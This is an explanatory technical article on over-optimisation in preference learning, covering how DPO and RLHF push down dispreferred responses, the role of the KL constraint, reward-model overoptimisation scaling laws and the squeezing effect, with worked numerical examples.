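# Over-optimisation in preference learning: what happens when dispreferred responses are pushed down too far, and what a KL constraint can do about it

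## How does preference learning use dispreferred responses, and where does the KL constraint come in?

Preference learning is a late stage in training a large language model. By then, the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller collection of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference learning then adjusts the model using comparisons. A judge marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more likely relative to the worse one. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both penalize change through a KL constraint, which should keep the trained model close to where it started.

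Both methods also lower the probability of responses that lost their comparison, and they can lower it too far. The probability removed from these responses moves to others, which may include ones that nobody judged. The model's output can then get worse while the training loss still improves.

### Comparisons

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt x, a preferred response y+ and a dispreferred response y− (many papers write "chosen" and "rejected"). A person or another model judges which response is better. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model of 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a typical dataset judged by a model. For each of 64,000 prompts, four language models each wrote a response and GPT-4 scored all four. The response with the highest score became y+, and one of the other three, picked at random, became y−. The model being trained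 wrote none of these responses. In the original DPO recipe, that model writes both responses before its training starts.

Judges compare responses instead of scoring them because scoring is harder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of preference learning to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

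Discarding the dispreferred responses and imitating only the preferred ones seems to work badly. When Tunstall and colleagues trained their model for one more epoch (one pass through the data) to imitate the top-ranked UltraFeedback responses, its score fell from 6.64 to 6.19 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. One epoch of DPO on pairs from the same dataset instead raised the score from 6.64 to 7.00. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise found that imitating only the preferred summaries brought no significant gain on a summarisation task. GPT-4 was the judge in both cases, so the size of the gap deserves some caution, but a good part of the useful signal evidently comes from the contrast with the dispreferred response.

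A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are very small. If each of 100 tokens has probability one half, the response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Practitioners therefore use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here about −69. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called a *policy*, π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one.

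The link between noisy judgements and a training signal is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model learns r by minimising −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) over the dataset.

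### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts,

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], again with y drawn from π.

The term inside the brackets is the *log-ratio* of a response, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Wolfe's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* gives the usual way to estimate the average, which is to sample a response from the current policy, add up its token log-probabilities under each model, and subtract the reference model's total from the policy's. A single log-ratio can be negative, but the average never is, and it equals zero only if the two distributions are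 identical. The order of the arguments matters because the average is taken over the current policy's responses, not the reference model's.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty encourages variety and keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. A reward model that has only scored ordinary prose may give absurd scores to anything else. In their style tasks, labellers judged the style, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lowering β, the weight on the penalty, lets the policy move further from the reference model in pursuit of reward, although runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances.

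The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses y.

Each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

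Put this in place of r in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_opt. Any other policy therefore falls short of the best attainable value by exactly β·KL(π‖π_opt), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as a Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

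Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and that the reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1 the unscaled weights are 0.6·e⁰ = 0.60 for A, 0.3·e¹ = 0.82 for B and 0.1·e² = 0.74 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 2.15, gives the probabilities. At β = 0.25 the exponents are four times as large.

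| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.946 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

Response A has almost disappeared, yet it contributes −0.01 to the KL divergence in the last column, because the average is taken over the new policy's responses and the new policy almost never produces A. Response C contributes 2.13. KL in this direction therefore barely penalises suppressing a response, and the penalty depends mostly on which responses gain the probability.

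### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over all responses of every length, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens alone. RLHF avoids computing Z(x) by using reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and gradually adjusts the policy. This works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

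Rafailov and colleagues noticed that Z(x) drops out if one only ever compares two responses to the same prompt. Take the expression for the reward from the proof above, write it once for y+ and once for y−, and subtract:

r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) = β·log(π_opt(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)) − β·log(π_opt(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x)).

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. The term β·log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in both rewards and cancels. In the example at β = 0.25, the log-ratio is 2.25 for C and −1.75 for B. These differ by 4, and multiplying by β gives a reward difference of 1.

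The log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one is the *margin*, m. With the policy in training in place of the unknown optimum, the loss that once trained the reward model becomes a loss for the policy itself:

L_DPO = −log σ(β·m), averaged over the dataset.

DPO training needs only the log-probabilities of two given texts under two models, with no separate reward model and no sampling. Wolfe points out that DPO still involves reward modelling. The log-ratio multiplied by β is itself a reward model, and DPO fits it to the comparisons the way RLHF fits its reward model.

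The KL penalty no longer appears explicitly in the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of π_ref. This is true of the derivation, but it doesn't establish whether the constraint keeps a real model close to π_ref during training. The cancellation that makes DPO practical also removes information, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A policy that makes both responses a thousand times less likely therefore has the same loss as before. The loss for that pair also doesn't include any other response.

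### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β·σ(−β·m)·[∇log π(y+|x) − ∇log π(y−|x)].

Each gradient descent step pushes log π(y+|x) up and log π(y−|x) down with equal strength, β·σ(−β·m). The two log-probabilities can still change by different amounts, because all responses share the same network parameters and their probabilities must sum to one.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and σ(−β·m) is 0.5. If the policy comes to favour the dispreferred response more than the reference model does, σ(−β·m) rises towards 1. As the margin grows above zero, σ(−β·m) falls to 0.12 when β·m is 2 and 0.02 when β·m is 4, but it never reaches zero at any finite margin.

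How soon the push fades depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At β = 0.1, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.12 only once the margin reaches 20, which means that the probability of y+ relative to y− has become nearly 500 million times larger. For responses of 200 tokens, that is a relative shift of about 10% per token. Training therefore keeps pushing the dispreferred response down long after the policy ranks the pair correctly.

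This fading factor is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient. π_ref is frozen, so its own gradient is zero, and it only sets the baseline from which the margin is measured. Any restraint DPO inherits from the KL penalty can therefore act only through how strongly the gradient pushes on each pair.

As a baseline in the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tried "unlikelihood" training, which raises log π(y+|x) and lowers log π(y−|x) without the fading factor. When summarising Reddit posts, the model degenerated into repeating the word "when" line after line. They blamed the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. This explanation makes sense because a log probability cannot exceed zero but has no lower bound, so the objective can keep improving by making y− less likely, regardless of what happens to the rest of the distribution.

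### Three failures that need separate names

*Over-optimisation* means that true quality falls while the training objective, or the learned reward, keeps improving. Researchers usually measure quality by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's output to a fixed alternative. *Likelihood displacement*, a term from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), means that the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall over training. *Overfitting* means that the loss on held-out comparisons rises while the loss on the training comparisons falls.

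The literature often treats these problems as one. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) calls likelihood displacement a "manifestation of over-optimization", while *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats over-optimisation in DPO as overfitting to the training set. This is somewhat understandable because the problems can occur in the same training run. But each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

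In the three-response example, displacement occurs without any loss of quality. B beats A, so a dataset would contain pairs with B as the preferred response. Yet at the exact optimum for β = 0.25, B's probability has dropped from 0.30 to 0.05 because C is better still. The DPO loss on the pair has improved from 0.69 to 0.31, and expected reward has almost quadrupled. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found something similar in real models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Win rates at first rose as the preferred responses lost probability, and fell only beyond a certain point. Displacement also doesn't imply overfitting, because the held-out loss depends on margins, and a margin can grow on unseen pairs while both of its log-ratios fall.

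Quality can also fall when the preferred response gains probability. Suppose that, for some prompt, y+ has probability 0.3 and true reward 2, y− has probability 0.5 and reward 1, and a third response, absent from the comparison data, has probability 0.2 and reward −3. Training changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The loss improves because y+ has become more likely and y− less likely, and it would also improve on any held-out comparison of the same two responses. But expected reward falls from 0.5 to −0.6. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses a similar case to make the general point that a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate, because probability can move to bad responses outside the data.

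*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results. Across models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and three preference losses, a higher likelihood for preferred responses did not reliably bring a higher win probability. A curve fitted the relation better than a straight line, with about a quarter less error. These patterns span many checkpoints and settings, so they do not isolate a single cause, but they are evidence against using the likelihood of the preferred response as a proxy for quality.

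Overfitting and over-optimisation can each occur without the other. In the 2024 summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, most runs with a weak KL constraint reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the first epoch and then declined. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline. Tunstall and colleagues found the opposite with Zephyr. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked its training pairs perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting, but its chat scores were best after three epochs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) compared win rate with held-out loss directly. In its DPO runs, the checkpoint with the best win rate did not have the lowest held-out loss, so a developer who followed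 the standard advice to stop at the lowest held-out loss would have kept a worse model.

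## How does quality change as preference training goes on?

Quality usually rises at first and then falls. Measuring the whole curve requires many new judgements at every checkpoint, which would be too expensive to collect from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a model in place of human judges.

Their stand-in was a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. They optimised either with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, or with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses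 and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 candidates, it was a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts gave smooth curves.

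With d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), and the starting model's average gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·log d).

Here a and b are fitted constants, different for the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and loses all its gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where KL is about 6, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, where KL is about 10. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near that point.

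Noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the downturn. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and gold scores were also normally distributed, selecting on the proxy would still raise the gold score, though by less than selecting on the gold score itself. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the downturn to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where the longer answer was better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

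### KL as a budget

Gao and colleagues treat KL as a resource that optimisation uses up. On this view, β is the penalty per unit of KL, which is distinct from a limit on the total distance a run may move from the reference model.

Gao and colleagues compared PPO runs with different KL penalties and found that, at a given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. A larger penalty made the run settle earlier, so its effect on gold score seems to be much like that of early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even their runs without a penalty had some restraint.

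Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the quality curve, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size made less difference than one might expect, and quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

How much KL can a given number of comparisons pay for? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model in which the rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If the data hold M comparisons, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the policy may move at most K from the reference model, then the expected gain in true reward is at most

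σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K accounts for the square root in the early rise. The other part arises because the data give no reason to expect a response outside the comparisons to be better than average. The learner can therefore gain no more than the best relevant response in the comparisons offers, and the maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2·log N). The useful KL budget thus grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units.

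To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit in M had an R² of only 0.57, but log M fit almost as well as √(log M). The data are therefore stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference model, and nobody has shown that the same law holds when training changes the policy's weights.

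A KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces much the same curve. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β and three losses, all functions of the margin m:

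- DPO: −log σ(β·m)
- IPO (identity preference optimization): (β·m − 1)²
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration): max(0, 1 − β·m)

IPO moves the margin towards 1/β, lowering it if it overshoots. SLiC raises the margin only until it reaches 1/β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. In the weakly constrained runs, it peaked early, after about 23,000 of the 92,000 comparisons, and then declined while KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO's win rate declined least, with lower KL at the same β and little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss stops pushing a pair apart once the margin reaches a set value. The decline therefore doesn't depend on DPO's push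 never quite reaching zero.

A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence for the hump comes from the pattern across many runs. The hump's exact shape is less certain. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

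Among models of the same size, the DPO loss and the accuracy with which the model ranked pairs were only weakly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were little help in detecting a decline in quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still fell at high KL.

This is puzzling because, in the standard account, over-optimisation happens when a policy keeps producing new responses and a separate, fallible model keeps scoring them. DPO training involves neither, and quality peaks too early for memorisation of repeated pairs to be the cause.

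Rafailov and colleagues explain this by how little the loss constrains the policy. DPO's built-in reward model, the log-ratio times β, assigns a reward to every possible response, but the dataset constrains at most 92,000 differences between these rewards. A vast number of policies fit those differences equally well, including some that give high probability to responses outside the data. In RLHF, an error in the reward model does harm only after the policy learns to exploit it, but in DPO the reward model is the policy, so an undeserved reward for an unseen response already makes that response more likely. The researchers reproduced the problem with a small recurrent network and a single comparison. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs distributed it differently.

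### Newer models

Quality still rises and then falls in at least one newer model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and score the results. At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined as KL grew. So did variants that add an imitation term or a length correction. Quality did not decline in this way with χPO, which uses a stricter penalty, or with the paper's proposed method, which reweights the training pairs by how likely the current policy makes them.

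This is a close replication on a better model, with the same summarisation task and a similarly weak constraint. The rise and fall in quality is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the Pythia models or of GPT-4 as a judge. The replication is much weaker evidence about other tasks, or about models far larger than 7 billion parameters, the largest size these DPO curves cover.

### How much of the fall comes from pushing responses down?

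Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and separately tracked the positive part of the DPO gradient, which pushes y+ up, and the negative part, which pushes y− down. After each run, they recorded the final model's answers to held-out prompts. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether a small step along one part alone would make those final answers more or less likely. To do this, they took the dot product of that part's gradient and the gradient of the final answers' negative log-likelihood.

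The positive and negative parts swapped roles during training. Early on, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers and the negative part moved it away. On Pythia, the negative part began to move the model towards those answers at around step 3,500, and the positive part began to move it away after about step 5,500. Qwen, trained with much larger batches, showed the same reversal between steps 120 and 150. The two gradients stayed within the same order of magnitude throughout, so a change in their relative size doesn't alone explain the swap.

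The measurement does not establish that the late negative push causes the decline, because it shows only which part, positive or negative, led the model to where it ended up. The final answers may be better or worse than the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on quality by removing one part at a time. Training on the positive part alone in the early phase lowered the win rate below that of ordinary DPO, which fits the poor results of pure imitation in the Zephyr and DPO papers. Continuing a late checkpoint on the negative part alone also did damage. The push on dispreferred responses thus supplies some of the gain, but it becomes harmful when nothing counterbalances it.

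They also gradually shifted weight from the positive part to the negative part, keeping the total constant. The table gives win rates against the model from before preference training, as judged by a language model.

| | Ordinary DPO | Alternative shifting schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 83.6–87.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 67.1% | 69.5–77.5% |

These are large gains, but the win rates don't correct for length, and judges tend to favour longer answers. On Pythia, quality dropped markedly by the end of two of three such schedules, once the negative part dominated, so timing and balance evidently matter a good deal.

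None of these experiments measures what share of the fall in an ordinary DPO run is due to the negative part. Removing one part changes how the model develops during training, which changes the remaining part's gradients and the values of the fading factor, so the effects of the two parts trained separately don't add up to the effect of training with both. Wang and colleagues also left the remaining part at its old strength when they removed the other, which reduced the total push as well as changing its direction. A more direct test would vary only the weight on the negative part and compare win rates at equal KL.

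## Where does the probability taken from a dispreferred response go?

The probability taken from a dispreferred response goes mostly to responses that were already likely. If the dispreferred response was itself likely, the probability it loses is spread among the others. If it was already unlikely, the most likely response can gain probability while almost all the others lose it, including good responses that no judge marked down. This follows from the last step of a language model's computation, which turns scores into probabilities.

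### A downward push on its own

A language model computes a score z, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all options j.

The effect of a push is easiest to see in a toy model that chooses among four complete responses and has a separate, freely adjustable score for each. A gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of response k changes the scores as follows:

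- the score of k falls by η·(1 − p_k)
- the score of every other response i rises by η·p_i.

The other scores rise because a response becomes less likely if its own score falls or if the sum in the denominator grows. Since the softmax uses exponentials, raising the score of a likely response adds the most to that sum, so likely responses get the largest increases. With η = 1, the results are:

| | A | B | C | D |
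|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| After pushing A down | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

Pushing D down lowers D's probability by less than 0.008. B and C, which the step did not target, lose about 0.075 between them, and A gains everything the other three lose. Two more such steps would raise A to 0.86 and lower B to 0.12. Pushing A down is much more benign, since A loses 0.161 and the other three all gain.

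For very small training steps, pushing down response k raises the probability of another response i exactly when p_i + p_k is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.46 here. When D is pushed down, another response needs a probability above 0.45 to gain, and only A has that. When A is pushed down, every other response gains, because A's probability of 0.60 is already above 0.46. The sum of squares is close to one when a single response dominates, so pushing down an already unlikely response does the most damage in a model with very concentrated predictions, where the other responses have the least room to gain.

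The downward push on a response's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the response's probability, so it approaches full strength as p falls towards zero, and nothing in the arithmetic stops the process. When training imitates a response, the upward push is also proportional to 1 − p, but it fades as the response becomes likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* describes a similar runaway, in which the gap between prediction and target grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

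DPO's fading factor does reduce the gradient as the margin grows, but it depends only on the margin, not on how unlikely the dispreferred response is. A response that the reference model would almost never produce starts with the same factor as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the problem to such "easy negatives". The loss on these pairs is small, but the factor often doesn't shrink the gradient enough.

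### Adding the upward push

DPO pairs every downward push with an equal upward push on the preferred response. In the toy model, the upward push lowers every other score in proportion to its probability, which exactly offsets the increases from the downward push. The net effect is to raise the preferred response's score by η and lower the dispreferred response's score by η. Since no other score rises, the preferred response's probability must rise.

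If B is preferred to D, for example, a step of size 1 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.398, 0.540, 0.060 and 0.002. A and C shrink by the same factor, so A no longer benefits from having been the most likely response. Responses that nobody judged can still gain probability. If D is preferred to A, the step gives 0.346, 0.470, 0.141 and 0.043, and B and C take 87% of the probability that A loses. But the preferred response gains probability in both cases.

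A single pair can therefore lower the probability of its own preferred response only if the model can't adjust each response's score independently. Real language models can't, because their responses share parameters and each token has its own context, the text before it.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the example of a preferred response that begins "I think" and a dispreferred one that begins "I don't believe". After the shared context "I", training pushes "think" up and "don't" down, and the softmax terms cancel. From the next token onwards, the contexts differ. Training then pushes each later token of the dispreferred response down in a context where it pushes nothing up, so the arithmetic of the lone push applies again.

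To test whether these effects add up, Ren trained a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. The preferred and dispreferred sequences were random and equally long. Upward pushes alone made the predictions flatter, while upward and downward pushes of equal strength made them noticeably more concentrated. Random sequences contain no preference to learn, so the concentration must come from the update rule. Ren's explanation is that upward pushes raise many different tokens, which spreads the probability out, while downward pushes all add probability to whichever token is already most likely.

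### Following the probability in real models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. They started from a general formula for how a training step in one context, u, changes the predictions in another context, o:

Δ log π(·|o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

G(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For imitation, it equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere. K(o, u) measures how strongly a change made for u carries over to o, by comparing how the scores in the two contexts depend on the model's parameters. A(o) converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities while keeping the total probability at one. A DPO step has two such terms with opposite signs, one for each response, and the fading factor scales both. In the toy model the two terms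 share the same K, which is why they cancelled.

The formula holds for small steps. To draw conclusions about a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of training examples on one another stays fairly stable. They checked this assumption on image classifiers and language models.

In a softmax classifier with fixed features, training against a single option provably lowers that option's probability and raises that of the most likely other option. The rest of the squeezing effect is a tendency, shown in an experiment with a 50-option classifier. When all options were about equally likely, the removed probability spread evenly. When a few options dominated and the one pushed down had a probability of about 0.00001, the top option rose and the others fell, even those that had been fairly likely. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 options, and language models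 typically choose among more than 50,000 tokens.

Ren and Sutherland then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons, taken either from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic-HH, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers. They tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. Imitation training steadily made the preferred responses more likely. Under DPO, every kind of response eventually became less likely: preferred and dispreferred responses, paraphrases of both, unrelated sentences and random strings of words. Preferred responses fell more slowly than their paraphrases, and dispreferred responses fell faster than theirs. We would expect this if each push acts most strongly on its target and more weakly on similar text.

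To find the missing probability, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. Imitation training had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves only from −130 to −90.

This is good evidence that next-token predictions became much more concentrated, but weaker evidence about complete responses. Each most likely token is predicted from the preceding text of the preferred response, not from the earlier most likely tokens, so together they may not form a response the model would write. Eight epochs is also a long DPO run, and a shorter one would presumably show a smaller change.

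Two further results support the explanation. When Ren and Sutherland trained the model to imitate preferred responses for longer before starting DPO, the log-probabilities fell faster once DPO began. Longer imitation makes predictions more concentrated and dispreferred responses less likely, and both should worsen squeezing. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports the same pattern in Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9, making them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of dispreferred responses fell by 26.4, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.9.

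A more direct test is to make dispreferred responses likely before pushing them down. Ren and Sutherland trained Qwen1.5-1.8B to imitate both responses in each pair before DPO. The most likely tokens then gained less probability during DPO, and other responses fell more slowly. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

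Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the same change. Unrelated responses lost 20 log units instead of 28, but preferred responses fell by 12.2, no better than before. Raising the dispreferred responses first therefore seems to limit the damage to other text without reliably protecting the preferred response. (Mouiche and Bahi's own remedy weakens the downward push on responses that are already unlikely.)

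Squeezing also differs from likelihood displacement, although some papers use the terms interchangeably. If the preferred response is already the most likely one, squeezing makes it even more likely. Whether squeezing does harm depends on which response was most likely before, which preference training does not determine. Razin and colleagues explain displacement differently, by how similarly the model represents the preferred and dispreferred responses internally.

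### Repetitive output

Concentrated predictions may explain why some models begin to repeat themselves after preference training. Once a phrase has appeared, repeating it is often a likely continuation, and a model with more concentrated predictions is less likely to sample anything else. Ren and Sutherland give two examples from their DPO-trained models. One consists of repeated thanks to the user, and the other is a long series of questions that all start with "What if it makes you". The repetitive output of the unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper also fits this explanation.

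The evidence for this link is thin. Ren and Sutherland say that repetition was less common when the model had first been trained to imitate both responses, but they give no rates. They also excluded degenerate outputs from their win-rate comparisons, so the 69% and 60% win rates do not include any benefit from less repetition.

### A steeper loss is not a stronger push

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, and Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, locate the problem in the loss function instead. Write π+ and π− for the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The slopes of the DPO loss with respect to these probabilities are

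- −β·σ(−β·m)/π+ for the preferred response
- +β·σ(−β·m)/π− for the dispreferred response.

The loss is steeper in π− than in π+ by a factor of π+/π−. The reference model affects only the margin m, which appears in both slopes, so it doesn't change this ratio. If π+ is 0.3 and π− is 0.01, the loss is 30 times steeper in π−. As π− approaches zero, the slope in π− grows without limit (for β below 1), while the slope in π+ approaches zero.

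Yan and colleagues derive their "3D" properties from this: a *drastic* drop in the dispreferred response's probability, *degradation* of training into suppression alone, and *dispersion* of probability to responses outside the data. They argue that once training stops pushing the preferred response up, its probability tends to fall along with that of the dispreferred one, because the two often share tokens and patterns.

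The slopes are correct, but they do not measure how hard training pushes. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, and the effect of θ on a probability is proportional to the probability itself: ∇π = π·∇log π. Multiplying the slope in π− by this gives

(β·σ(−β·m)/π−) · π−·∇log π− = β·σ(−β·m)·∇log π−.

The small probability cancels, and the same happens for π+, so the two log-probabilities get equal and opposite pushes, as in the standard DPO gradient. In the example, the loss is 30 times steeper in π− than in π+, but equal-sized changes in the two log-probabilities move π− only one thirtieth as much as π+. Cho and colleagues write the gradient in this balanced form when they analyse a different loss. The slope in π− can go to infinity while the push on the dispreferred response fades as the margin grows.

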